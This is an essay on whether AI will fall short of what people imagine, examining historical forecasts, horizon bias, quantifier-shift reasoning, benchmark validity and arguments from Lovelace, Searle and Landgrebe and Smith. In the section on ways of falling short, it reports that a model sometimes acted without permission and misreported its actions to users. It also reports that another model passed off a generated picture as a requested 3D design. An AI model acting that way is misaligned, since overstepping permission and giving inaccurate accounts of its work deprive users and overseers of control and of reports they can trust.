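# Will AI fall short of what people imagine? The argument from the history of technology

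## The claim and the people who make it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Researchers have worked under that name since the 1950s, and for most of that time they promised more than they delivered. According to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, disappointment was the main theme of the field's history up to the early 2000s, apart from a short boom in the 1980s. Programs that did well on small laboratory problems failed on larger, practical ones.

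Some people argue from this record that AI will never have the powers others ascribe to it, because it is artificial and because people have always imagined more than they could build. Others conclude only that the machines will come later than promised or turn out less useful.

AI systems in October 2026 converse fluently on almost any subject, and people use them for tasks as ordinary as working out why a truck will not run. The systems have also advanced far enough in mathematics that three computer scientists rushed out a result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof of one of the biggest problems in their field (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

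Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Other definitions differ. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a Georgetown University study of the debate, requires only human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks". The standard also changes over time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites a friend of its writer, who thinks most people in 1995 would already have called today's systems humanlike. Anyone who predicts that machines will never equal human intelligence therefore has to set the standard in advance, or no result could count against the prediction.

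What a system can do when tested, its capability, is also different from its adoption, which is how much people use that capability and how this affects work and output. A program might read X-rays as well as a radiologist and still change very little in hospitals.

### The argument in two premises

As its holders put it, the argument runs:

1. AI is artificial: people design and build it.
2. Human imagination always runs ahead of what people can build.
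3. So AI will not reach what people imagine for it.

The first premise has two readings. The milder is that AI is one of the things people make, so the history of such things applies to it. The stronger is that a manufactured mind must lack something a grown one has; Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, argue for a mathematical barrier. The two readings are independent, and several well-known sceptics accept only the milder one.

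The second premise is a claim about a track record, so testing it requires counting past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case with, and the base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. If a historian collects 200 old forecasts of new machines and finds that 60 came true, the base rate of success in that class is 30%. A different class, such as forecasts by engineers only, might give a very different figure.

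### From "later" to "never"

*It's Time to Recalibrate Our AI Expectations* (O'Connell, 2022) states the everyday form of the second premise: "Human imaginations always outpace technology." Dan O'Connell, then an executive at the communications software company Dialpad, wrote that what he can imagine in a minute takes a decade to become tangible. His evidence included a dictation program of the mid-1990s that he gave up on after training it for 60 hours, and the self-driving cars that Tesla, Toyota, General Motors and Google had promised by the end of 2020. By "always" he meant only that technology arrives later than people imagine. He had "no doubt that we can get there" with AI agents that handle customers' calls, but he expected them to take longer than people thought.

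O'Connell's main example has aged awkwardly. When he first used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, in 2013 by his account, he imagined that he would be having full conversations with an AI assistant within five or ten years. In May 2022 he said this had been too optimistic and that real conversation was still a long way off. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT that November, within the ten years. O'Connell wanted a machine that knows what a dog is, and people still argue over whether chatbots know anything in that sense. But his original guess about what users would soon be able to do was more accurate than his 2022 correction.

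In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) turn the saying into a claim about psychology. They define horizon bias as the modern tendency to believe that whatever we can envisage doing with technology is "therefore imminently in reach". In the Project Syndicate interview *Nicholas Agar Says More…*, Agar, a philosopher, described how it takes hold. Someone sells an enticing vision, such as a colony on Mars or a wholesale cure for cancer, and then tells a story in which that future is close. The audience accepts the whole story because no step is impossible and each comes with the sort of detail found in hard science fiction.

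Whatley and Agar (2025) explain why such a story misleads even when each step is sound. A sequence of steps is a simplified model, and it always differs somewhere from the world. They point to Elon Musk's target date for a mission to Mars, which has moved from 2022 to 2024, 2026 and then 2028. Agar does not make this criticism of every ambitious project. He says the engineers of the moon landing had planned it to the last boring detail.

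The bias concerns nearness. Whatley and Agar state outright that they do not mean to call either the utopian or the dystopian vision of AI impossible, and one of their historical cases shows the difference well. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century monk, foresaw self-propelled vehicles and flying machines. He was badly wrong about when, and right that people would build them. Agar and colleagues also describe a kind of failure that has nothing to do with dates. Cancer researchers of the early 1970s, they write, expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. The drugs improved on what came before and so count as a success, but against the original promise they count as a failure. (The book adds that people forget such failed hopes, which would make the record look better than it is.)

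In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity, the supposed point at which self-improving machines carry technological change beyond human control. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, said in it that being able to visualise a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. Nordmann (2008) went further in *Singular Simplicity*, part of the same report, and called the story of the singularity "simple--and wrong".

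Pinker's point is logically sound, and it matters in practice. Whatley and Agar note that even Jane McGonigal, a professional futurist, concedes that picturing an event in vivid detail makes people think it more likely. But the point only removes a bad reason for expecting a technology and gives no reason to doubt one, since people have also visualised many things that they went on to build. Pinker's argument also doesn't depend on AI being artificial. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) holds that physical processes can explain the brain's cognitive feats, and he treats Alan Turing's work on computation as a vindication of the old idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation. He therefore accepts that a machine could in principle do what a brain does.

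Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of current AI, also does not claim that AGI will never arrive. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) lists among his core beliefs that AGI is achievable, though he doubts that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will get there. Shermer (2012) moves from delay to impossibility in a joke, predicting in *In the Year 9595* that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". The joke depends on the assumption that something postponed many times will be postponed for ever, which past delays alone cannot establish.

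John Horgan, a science journalist, makes the strong claim. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, published in Scientific American in December 2020, he wrote that machines will never equal human intelligence and "will always remain mere machines". He called this "my guess, and my hope".

One of Horgan's reasons was his own experience. In 1984 he edited an article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. An "AI winter" followed, a slump in confidence and funding. When Horgan contacted him years later, Hayes-Roth admitted that AI had fallen short, and explained that a program built for one specialised task, such as chess, does not adapt easily to another. Horgan also cited Erik Larson, an AI entrepreneur and writer who argues that success on narrow tasks does not bring general intelligence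 any closer. Another of Horgan's reasons was that the mind, in his view, remains as mysterious as ever after decades of neuroscience.

These reasons are not equally strong. The failed forecast of 1984 shows that an expert was wrong to say "soon". Hayes-Roth's remark about specialised programs was fair in 1998 but fits poorly with a single chatbot that converses, writes and helps to mend a truck. The mystery of the mind would block machine intelligence only if engineers had to understand minds before they could match them, and Horgan gives no argument that they must. His article also fails to separate capability from adoption. Yoshua Bengio's complaint that machines need far more examples than people do concerns capability, while Jeffrey Funk's finding that many of 40 AI start-ups were less valuable to society than the hype implied concerns adoption and would be compatible with very able machines.

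Horgan has since partly changed his view. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he admitted that ChatGPT "caught me by surprise" and that he now takes the singularity seriously, partly because very rich and powerful men believe in it. He stood by his 2008 description of it as a pseudoscientific fantasy. In June 2026, in *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI* (2026), he called the explosion of AI the biggest science story of his career. A month later, in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It* (2026), he wrote that researchers had solved "one seemingly insurmountable problem after another", but he still dismissed superintelligent robots that destroy humanity as science fiction. He fears how rich and powerful people will use AI. In these columns he neither repeats nor retracts his 2020 guess.

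### The opposite reading of the same history

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reached nearly the opposite view in *Futurism's Track Record*, a short essay from about 2014. After tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention, he had the impression that "elite common sense", the informed opinion of a given time, almost always massively underestimates what will become feasible. He thought futurists had judged feasibility far better, provided their predictions did not grossly violate known physics. But they were often too optimistic about dates, and like everyone else they showed little ability to foresee social consequences or which working inventions would sell.

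On dates, then, Muehlhauser and the critics of horizon bias agree. He and Horgan part over whether the imagined thing arrives at all.

The evidence behind the essay is thin. Muehlhauser himself called his conclusions impressions and said that a systematic survey would be better. For technologies whose feasibility is still undecided, he looked at which way informed opinion was moving. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought AGI feasible, more did by 1980, and still more did when he wrote, so he counted the trend in Turing's favour. This evidence is weak because it relies on shifts in the same informed opinion that he considers a poor judge of feasibility, and that opinion could shift back.

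His readers also raised the problem of choosing a reference class. One complained that futurists had entirely missed home computers and the web. Another answered that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine in a 1946 story. Someone replied that pulp science fiction writers had produced so much, in such variety, that a search would find a match for almost any invention. A count that includes fiction will contain more hits than a count of sober forecasts, but also far more misses. Another reader cited Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* as finding that most predictions fail and that they err towards optimism more often than caution. This counts against Muehlhauser if one includes predictions of every kind.

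### Where the parties stand

Fisher and Severini give the most useful classification of these positions. "Transformationalists" expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, depending on how much certainty its members claim.

Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued this from 1983 on, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the idea most fully. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off. But he claims that each new technology builds on the last and climbs more steeply, so that the whole chain grows exponentially and reaches the singularity in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists consider the change only probable. Their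 main example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technologically feasible, two conditions he thought likely but could not guarantee.

Weak skeptics will make long-range forecasts but use other models. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil drew on, thinks Kurzweil mistook the steep middle of one large S-curve for an endless exponential. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting altogether, or at least refuse to give it priority. Fisher and Severini put the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden in this group, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. They also include the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, though for a different reason, since both tie intelligence to biology.

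Horgan's "never" is hard to place among these positions. He shares Searle's conclusion but not his argument, and Boden's kind of scepticism would rule out the claim because "never" is the longest-range forecast possible.

Both camps have made wrong forecasts by fitting curves to past data. The historian Henry Adams, an early transformationalist, calculated in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

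Three questions divide the camps, in Fisher and Severini's account:

- Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they know if they had?
- Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology at all?
- Will innovation speed up, hold steady or slow down?

They explain the last of these in terms of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that multiply as an economy grows more complex, and innovations (I), the new ideas that overcome them. The economy stagnates if B grows faster than I, grows steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches something like Kurzweil's singularity if I grows faster than B. Skeptics can cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

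Fisher and Severini conclude that those who expect transformation carry the heavier burden of argument. They say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must also believe that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. The strongest transformationalists must be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini regard as closer to faith than to science. They accept that the weaker, probabilistic version can be defended.

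This seems right as an argument against the claim that AGI is inevitable. But the list probably requires too much of someone who merely expects AGI, because a system could reach human-level performance through steady progress without exponential growth. Fisher and Severini also examine only one side's burden of proof this way. Someone who says AGI will never arrive has to show that no method will ever do what brains already do, and a record of missed deadlines is far from enough to show that.

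## Stating the claim so that evidence can test it

The saying that imagination always outruns what people can build has at least three readings:

- At every moment, people have imagined something that nobody has built yet.
- People never build most of the things they imagine.
- People will never build one particular thing they have imagined, here AGI.

There will almost certainly always be something people have imagined but not built. People can imagine a machine faster than they can build it, and anyone who finishes one can immediately imagine a better one. The claim would be false only if people ran out of ideas or could build them instantly. It is useless as evidence about AI because it would be true whether people build AGI in 2035 or never build it.

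We can count how many imagined things people go on to build, and researchers have counted how old technology forecasts turned out. A low count would be a reason to lower the odds on AGI, but not to zero. If people build one in ten of the things they imagine, AGI may still be among those they build. So neither the permanent gap nor a poor success rate shows that people will never build AGI.

### The order of "always" and "some"

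Arguing from the permanent gap to "never" is a mistake that logicians call a quantifier shift, because it changes the order of quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some" that set how many cases a statement covers. Let U(x, t) mean "x is unbuilt at time t". The premise is that at every time some thing is unbuilt, ∀t ∃x U(x, t), and that thing can differ from one time to the next. The conclusion requires a single thing that is unbuilt at all times, ∃x ∀t U(x, t), which doesn't follow from the premise.

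Fallacy Files' *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy* gives a standard example of the mistake, which is to infer from "everybody loves someone" that there is somebody whom everyone loves. According to *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, a University of Arkansas handout, Thomas Aquinas made the same mistake when he argued that because each thing at some time does not exist, at some time nothing existed.

Similarly, a school always has pupils who have not graduated, because new ones keep arriving. It doesn't follow that some pupil will never graduate, let alone that a particular pupil won't. The argument about AI relies on the same two steps, first that some imagined machines will never be built, and then that AGI is one of them. Some, such as perpetual-motion machines, surely never will be, but a sceptic has to show that AGI belongs with them.

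### Two worlds with the same backlog

Suppose people imagine 10 new machines a year and build each one exactly 40 years later. After the first 40 years, 10 × 40 = 400 machines are always waiting to be built. (This is a case of Little's law in queueing theory, in which the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait.) If people then start to imagine 20 machines a year, the backlog eventually doubles to 800, so the gap between imagination and capability widens even though people still build every machine they imagine.

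Now suppose people still imagine 10 machines a year but only ever build half of them. At the end of year 100, all 400 ideas from the last 40 years are unbuilt, as before, along with 300 older ones, five from each of the first 60 years, that nobody will ever build. An observer who knows only that there has always been a backlog cannot tell this world from the one in which every idea succeeds. A complete list of unbuilt ideas would distinguish them, because it stays at 400 if every idea succeeds and grows by five a year if only half do. But people don't keep complete lists, and if they forget any idea that is still unbuilt after 40 years, they remember exactly 400 in both worlds.

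To tell the two worlds apart, someone has to follow all the ideas from a single year and count how many get built. After forty years, people have built all ten in one world and five in the other. Real delays vary far more than in this example. People built flying machines more than six centuries after Roger Bacon described them, so the age of an unbuilt idea is only weak evidence that nobody will ever build it.

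### Four ways of falling short

A machine may never arrive. It may also arrive late, work less reliably or cost more than promised, or change less than promised.

Only a limit set by physics, mathematics or logic could prove that a machine will never do something, and a single working machine would disprove it. Whether a technology is late is much easier to check, as long as somebody named a date. The carmakers who promised self-driving cars by the end of 2020 missed that date, and later success would not change that.

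Reliability can be measured as a success rate, and the rate a user requires greatly affects what a model can do. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that a leading model can work unaided for 12 hours if the required success rate is 50%, but for only 70 minutes if it is 80%. But a success rate does not capture every kind of failure. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which, as Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports, it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

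The useful measure of cost is the price of an acceptable result, including the failed attempts. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as floor plans and advertising videos. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did 15.8% of them at least as well as the professional, on a budget of up to $150 each. If every attempt had used its whole budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in computing (150 ÷ 0.158). The original clients paid about $600 on average, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The $950 is an upper limit, because many attempts may have cost less and a sensible client would give the model only the kinds of work it does well.

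Whether AI matters less than promised depends on hiring, prices and output, so no test of a model can settle it. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A prediction that freelancing would end would have been wrong by a wide margin, but the 7% doesn't measure how capable the chatbots are. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports larger budgets for AI-related projects, but both companies have a commercial interest in that finding.

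### Whose imagination

A novel about a thinking robot isn't a prediction, so the absence of such robots doesn't prove the novelist wrong. Companies that announce one are trying to sell something, and they may choose words that no result can contradict. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. One reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, and Brockman answered, according to Huxiu, that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission.

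OpenAI's charter defines AGI more exactly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* also cites a press report that the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft set the threshold for AGI at about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check whether profits had reached that figure, but they would depend on demand as well as on what the systems can do.

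Expert forecasts that come with a date and a definition are the best material for a test. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, contains both a forecast of this kind and a thought experiment. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The passing of a date cannot refute this argument, because it concerns what would happen if someone built such a machine. A critic has to attack the reasoning, for instance by arguing that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

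But Good also wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), and nobody did. This one miss has no bearing on the thought experiment and cannot refute a claim of "more probable than not", but it does count against Good's sense of timing.

### A ladder of targets

Each of these targets for "human-level" AI has a threshold, and they run roughly from easier to harder:

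1. Hold a conversation. In typed chats of a fixed length, judges identify the machine no more often than they would by guessing. Alan Turing made a forecast of this kind in 1950.
2. Do paid freelance projects. An AI system completes a set share of the Remote Labor Index, say 90%, at least as well as the professionals did. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).
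3. Match experts at a computer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Ethan Mollick, who writes that newsletter, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI on the strength of his own trials. A stricter check would fix the tasks and the experts beforehand.
4. Beat typical workers at nearly everything. Machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, the definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).
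5. Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls this high-level machine intelligence.
6. Replace all paid intellectual work. In every occupation that consists of thinking, employers actually use machines instead of people.

Replacing all paid intellectual work requires adoption as well as capability, because customers or legislators may still prefer people after the machines are good enough.

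Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do so in every occupation. The researchers put the second much later, with a 50% chance only after 122 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online edition of a survey more than a decade old, asked about machines that could carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. The paper says that, in hindsight, the survey should have explained "most", because most professions are not the same as the professions in which most people work. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

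Claims that use a label without a threshold are even harder to test. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Infobae points out that the new word has the old legal definition for now. A forecast that superintelligence would exist by 2027 would therefore count as correct if judged by the word alone, even though only the name had changed.

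The order of the ladder's rungs is also only approximate. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that take people longer. They take minutes to do coding or digital art that takes people hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A system could therefore reach a high rung while still failing at some tasks that look easy.

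### How standards move

People often stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. The usual example is chess, which many people considered a sign of intelligence until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics then objected that the machine had only calculated by brute force. Speech recognition was once a central problem of AI, but people now see it as ordinary software.

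If intelligence means whatever machines cannot yet do, a forecast that they will never be intelligent is true by definition. Arguments about what counts as intelligent go back almost to the start of the field. Good (1962) wrote that the cliché that computers do nothing intelligent had "begun to wear thin", since programs could now play draughts and prove simple theorems. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good thought this proof was better than what the programmers would have come up with.

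Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, at Stanford, tested a related reaction in an experiment that Simmons describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023). About 800 people read an article, half of them on advances in AI and half on trees, and then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that set people apart from machines, such as personality, morality and relationships. The researchers had also expected them to give lower ratings to logic and other traits that people share with AI, but they did not. The experiment measured views about what makes someone human, not what counts as intelligence, so it supports the AI effect only indirectly.

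### When the test was a poor stand-in

A sceptic can sometimes reject a result without moving the goalposts, because the test may have been a poor measure of the ability that people had in mind, and a machine could pass it without having that ability. Psychologists call this question construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. For example, a person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that a lawyer needs to do, but a machine that passes may not be able to. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on this point: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

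Many tests of AI are open to this objection. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition at all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests named for the same concept often rank models differently, so they cannot all be measuring that concept well.

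Even the score on a single test can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with special software around the model and 62.7% with the neutral set-up. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the test's organisers say even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

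The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work, but it still needs careful judges. For one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the client wanted was malformed. Human judges accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried accepted 17.9%.

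The timing of an objection can help show whether it is fair or a moved goalpost. Brand and Burnham wrote in February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, that high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. The tasks come with complete instructions, whereas workers usually have to find out what a client wants and revise the result. Brand and Burnham raised this objection before the score reached 41%, so it was not a response to that result. They also expected that high scores would lead people to delegate more of the work and spend more of their time checking it. A critic who finds a flaw in a test only after a machine has passed it should at least name the missing ability and propose a test for it.

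How much a failed test shows depends on how the test differs from the job. If freelance projects are simply easier than a whole job, a machine that fails at them cannot do the job either. In that case, the early score of 2.5% was good evidence that AI could not do the job at the time, even though 41% is incomplete evidence that it can now. But if a test measures a different ability from the one the job requires, as a bar exam may, neither passing nor failing shows much about whether the machine can do the job.

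## Whether being artificial limits what a machine can do

The premise that AI is artificial sounds like a reason for doubt mainly because the word "artificial" has two meanings. An artificial flower is only an imitation of a flower, but artificial light is real light that people produce. Someone who uses "artificial" to mean "imitation" has already assumed that artificial intelligence is not intelligence. If the word means "made by people", the premise is true but implies nothing about what the machines can do.

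Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, discussed this ambiguity in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He noted that synonyms for "artificial" include "sham" and "spurious", and proposed using the word neutrally for whatever people make. He also pointed out that people call coloured glass an "artificial" sapphire, but call a manufactured stone with a sapphire's chemistry "synthetic". The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar contrast in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), where he distinguished fake diamonds from synthetic ones, which are real diamonds despite being manufactured. Haugeland thought AI researchers wanted to make real intelligence, not an imitation.

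Many artificial things share some properties with their natural counterparts and lack others. An artificial sweetener tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. So we have to ask about each property separately, because we can't infer the answer from the label "artificial". A chemist can confirm that a synthetic diamond is diamond by checking how its carbon atoms are arranged, but there is no agreed test of that kind for intelligence.

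A few words include a thing's origin in their meaning. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because only the issuing bank can produce a real one. Someone could define intelligence similarly, as something only living creatures have. But a machine that lacked intelligence under that definition might still do everything an intelligent person does.

### Makers and what they make

A crane can lift more than the engineers who designed it can, so people can build things stronger than themselves. The idea that a made thing cannot surpass its maker is more tempting when applied to thought. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, gave the classic version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". According to MacTutor's *Quotations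 Ada Lovelace*, she added that its job is to help people make available what they already know.

Although Lovelace denied that the engine could begin anything of its own, she expected it to surpass people at calculation. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Ada Lovelace and the Analytical Engine* (2018), she thought people might invent mathematical laws at will, set the engine to work on them, and get results they would not otherwise have thought to seek. In another note, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform. She thought this might be its greatest value, since some calculations that matter to science are so long that people can hardly do them.

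She also warned against misjudging the engine in either direction. In the note containing her remark about originality, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she cautioned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that people first overrate a new thing, then undervalue it once they discover that they expected too much.

Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), writing that machines often took him by surprise. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. But someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move in every position. Turing also proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

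Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program of this kind to play draughts. It looked a few moves ahead and gave each position a score, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures a feature, such as the number of pieces, and each w is that feature's weight. The program compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. One copy learned in this way while playing against another whose weights stayed fixed. If the learner won, its opponent received the improved weights.

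Samuel reported in 1959 that a checkers program could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. He supplied the rules, the aim of the game and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much weight to give each feature.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in May 1960 that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. Samuel disputed this in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

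Samuel was denying that the machine has intentions beyond those its programmers give it. He could hardly deny that a program can outplay its author, since his own had outplayed him. In one sense he was right that nothing new comes out, because the program's moves followed from its instructions and the games it had played. But every theorem in Euclid also follows from the axioms, and mathematicians still had to find the theorems. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions, however long it takes to work out, Samuel's remark doesn't limit how well the machine can play.

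### What Searle's argument denies

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. He concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

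Some critics answer that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and room. But both sides accept that the answers are perfect, because the story assumes this. So even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument leaves open how well a machine can perform. He also did not think that being artificial was the obstacle, and wrote that a man-made machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours.

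In *Not to Worry–AI Isn’t Going to Take Over*, the engineer Robert Marks (2017) tries to draw a forecast from Searle's argument. He describes a man called Pudge who looks up each Chinese message in filing cabinets and copies out the reply he finds there. Marks compares Pudge with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without, he says, understanding the questions. He concludes that computers will not overtake people. But if Watson understood nothing, its lack of understanding did not stop it from beating the human champions, and Marks needs some further reason to think that it would stop a machine elsewhere.

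The filing cabinets also make conversation look easier than it is. If a message has 20 words and each word could be any of ten, there are 10²⁰ possible messages, far more than anyone could file. A program that replies sensibly to messages it has never received must do more than look up answers.

Marks's other argument is mathematical. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This limit would separate machines from people only if people could solve the problem for every program, and nobody has shown that they can. Marks says that our brains go beyond Turing's machines in many ways, and cites Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that brains rely on quantum processes no computer can simulate. But if that theory is correct and engineers build a device that works the same way, Marks expects it to do what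 brains do, and advises readers to be "very afraid". So he too thinks the limit applies to computers but not to everything people could make.

### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most ambitious current case that machines are limited in principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the thesis, from a book they first published in 2022, that no machine will ever match human general intelligence. They are materialists and do not claim that the mind has a non-physical part.

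Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts, and have no fixed set of possible states. A human being living in a society is a complex system. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. They argue that if nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, no computer can reproduce it, however fast the computer is.

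Their reason for thinking that nobody can construct one is that complex systems are not ergodic. A system is ergodic if it has no separate regions that it can enter and never leave. More exactly, any set of states that the system's dynamics leave unchanged must have probability 0 or 1. It follows, by a theorem that the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931, that the average of a quantity along one long run equals its average over all possible states:

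lim (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f] as n → ∞

Here x is the starting state, T moves the system forward one step, f is the quantity measured, the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1, and E[f] is the average over all states. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each particle is equally likely to be anywhere over time. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the average over time never settles, and what one observer sees depends on the history of that run.

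The physicist Ole Peters gives the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,150 (100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰), while the typical player has about 52 cents (100 × 0.9⁵⁰). Only about one player in seven comes out ahead, and a few very large winners pull up the average.

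Developers train a machine learning model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average is a good guide to future errors if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world they do not, so even excellent results on training and test data don't guarantee that a model will do well on future cases. They conclude that nobody can ever adequately sample human intelligence or its surroundings, because both are non-ergodic.

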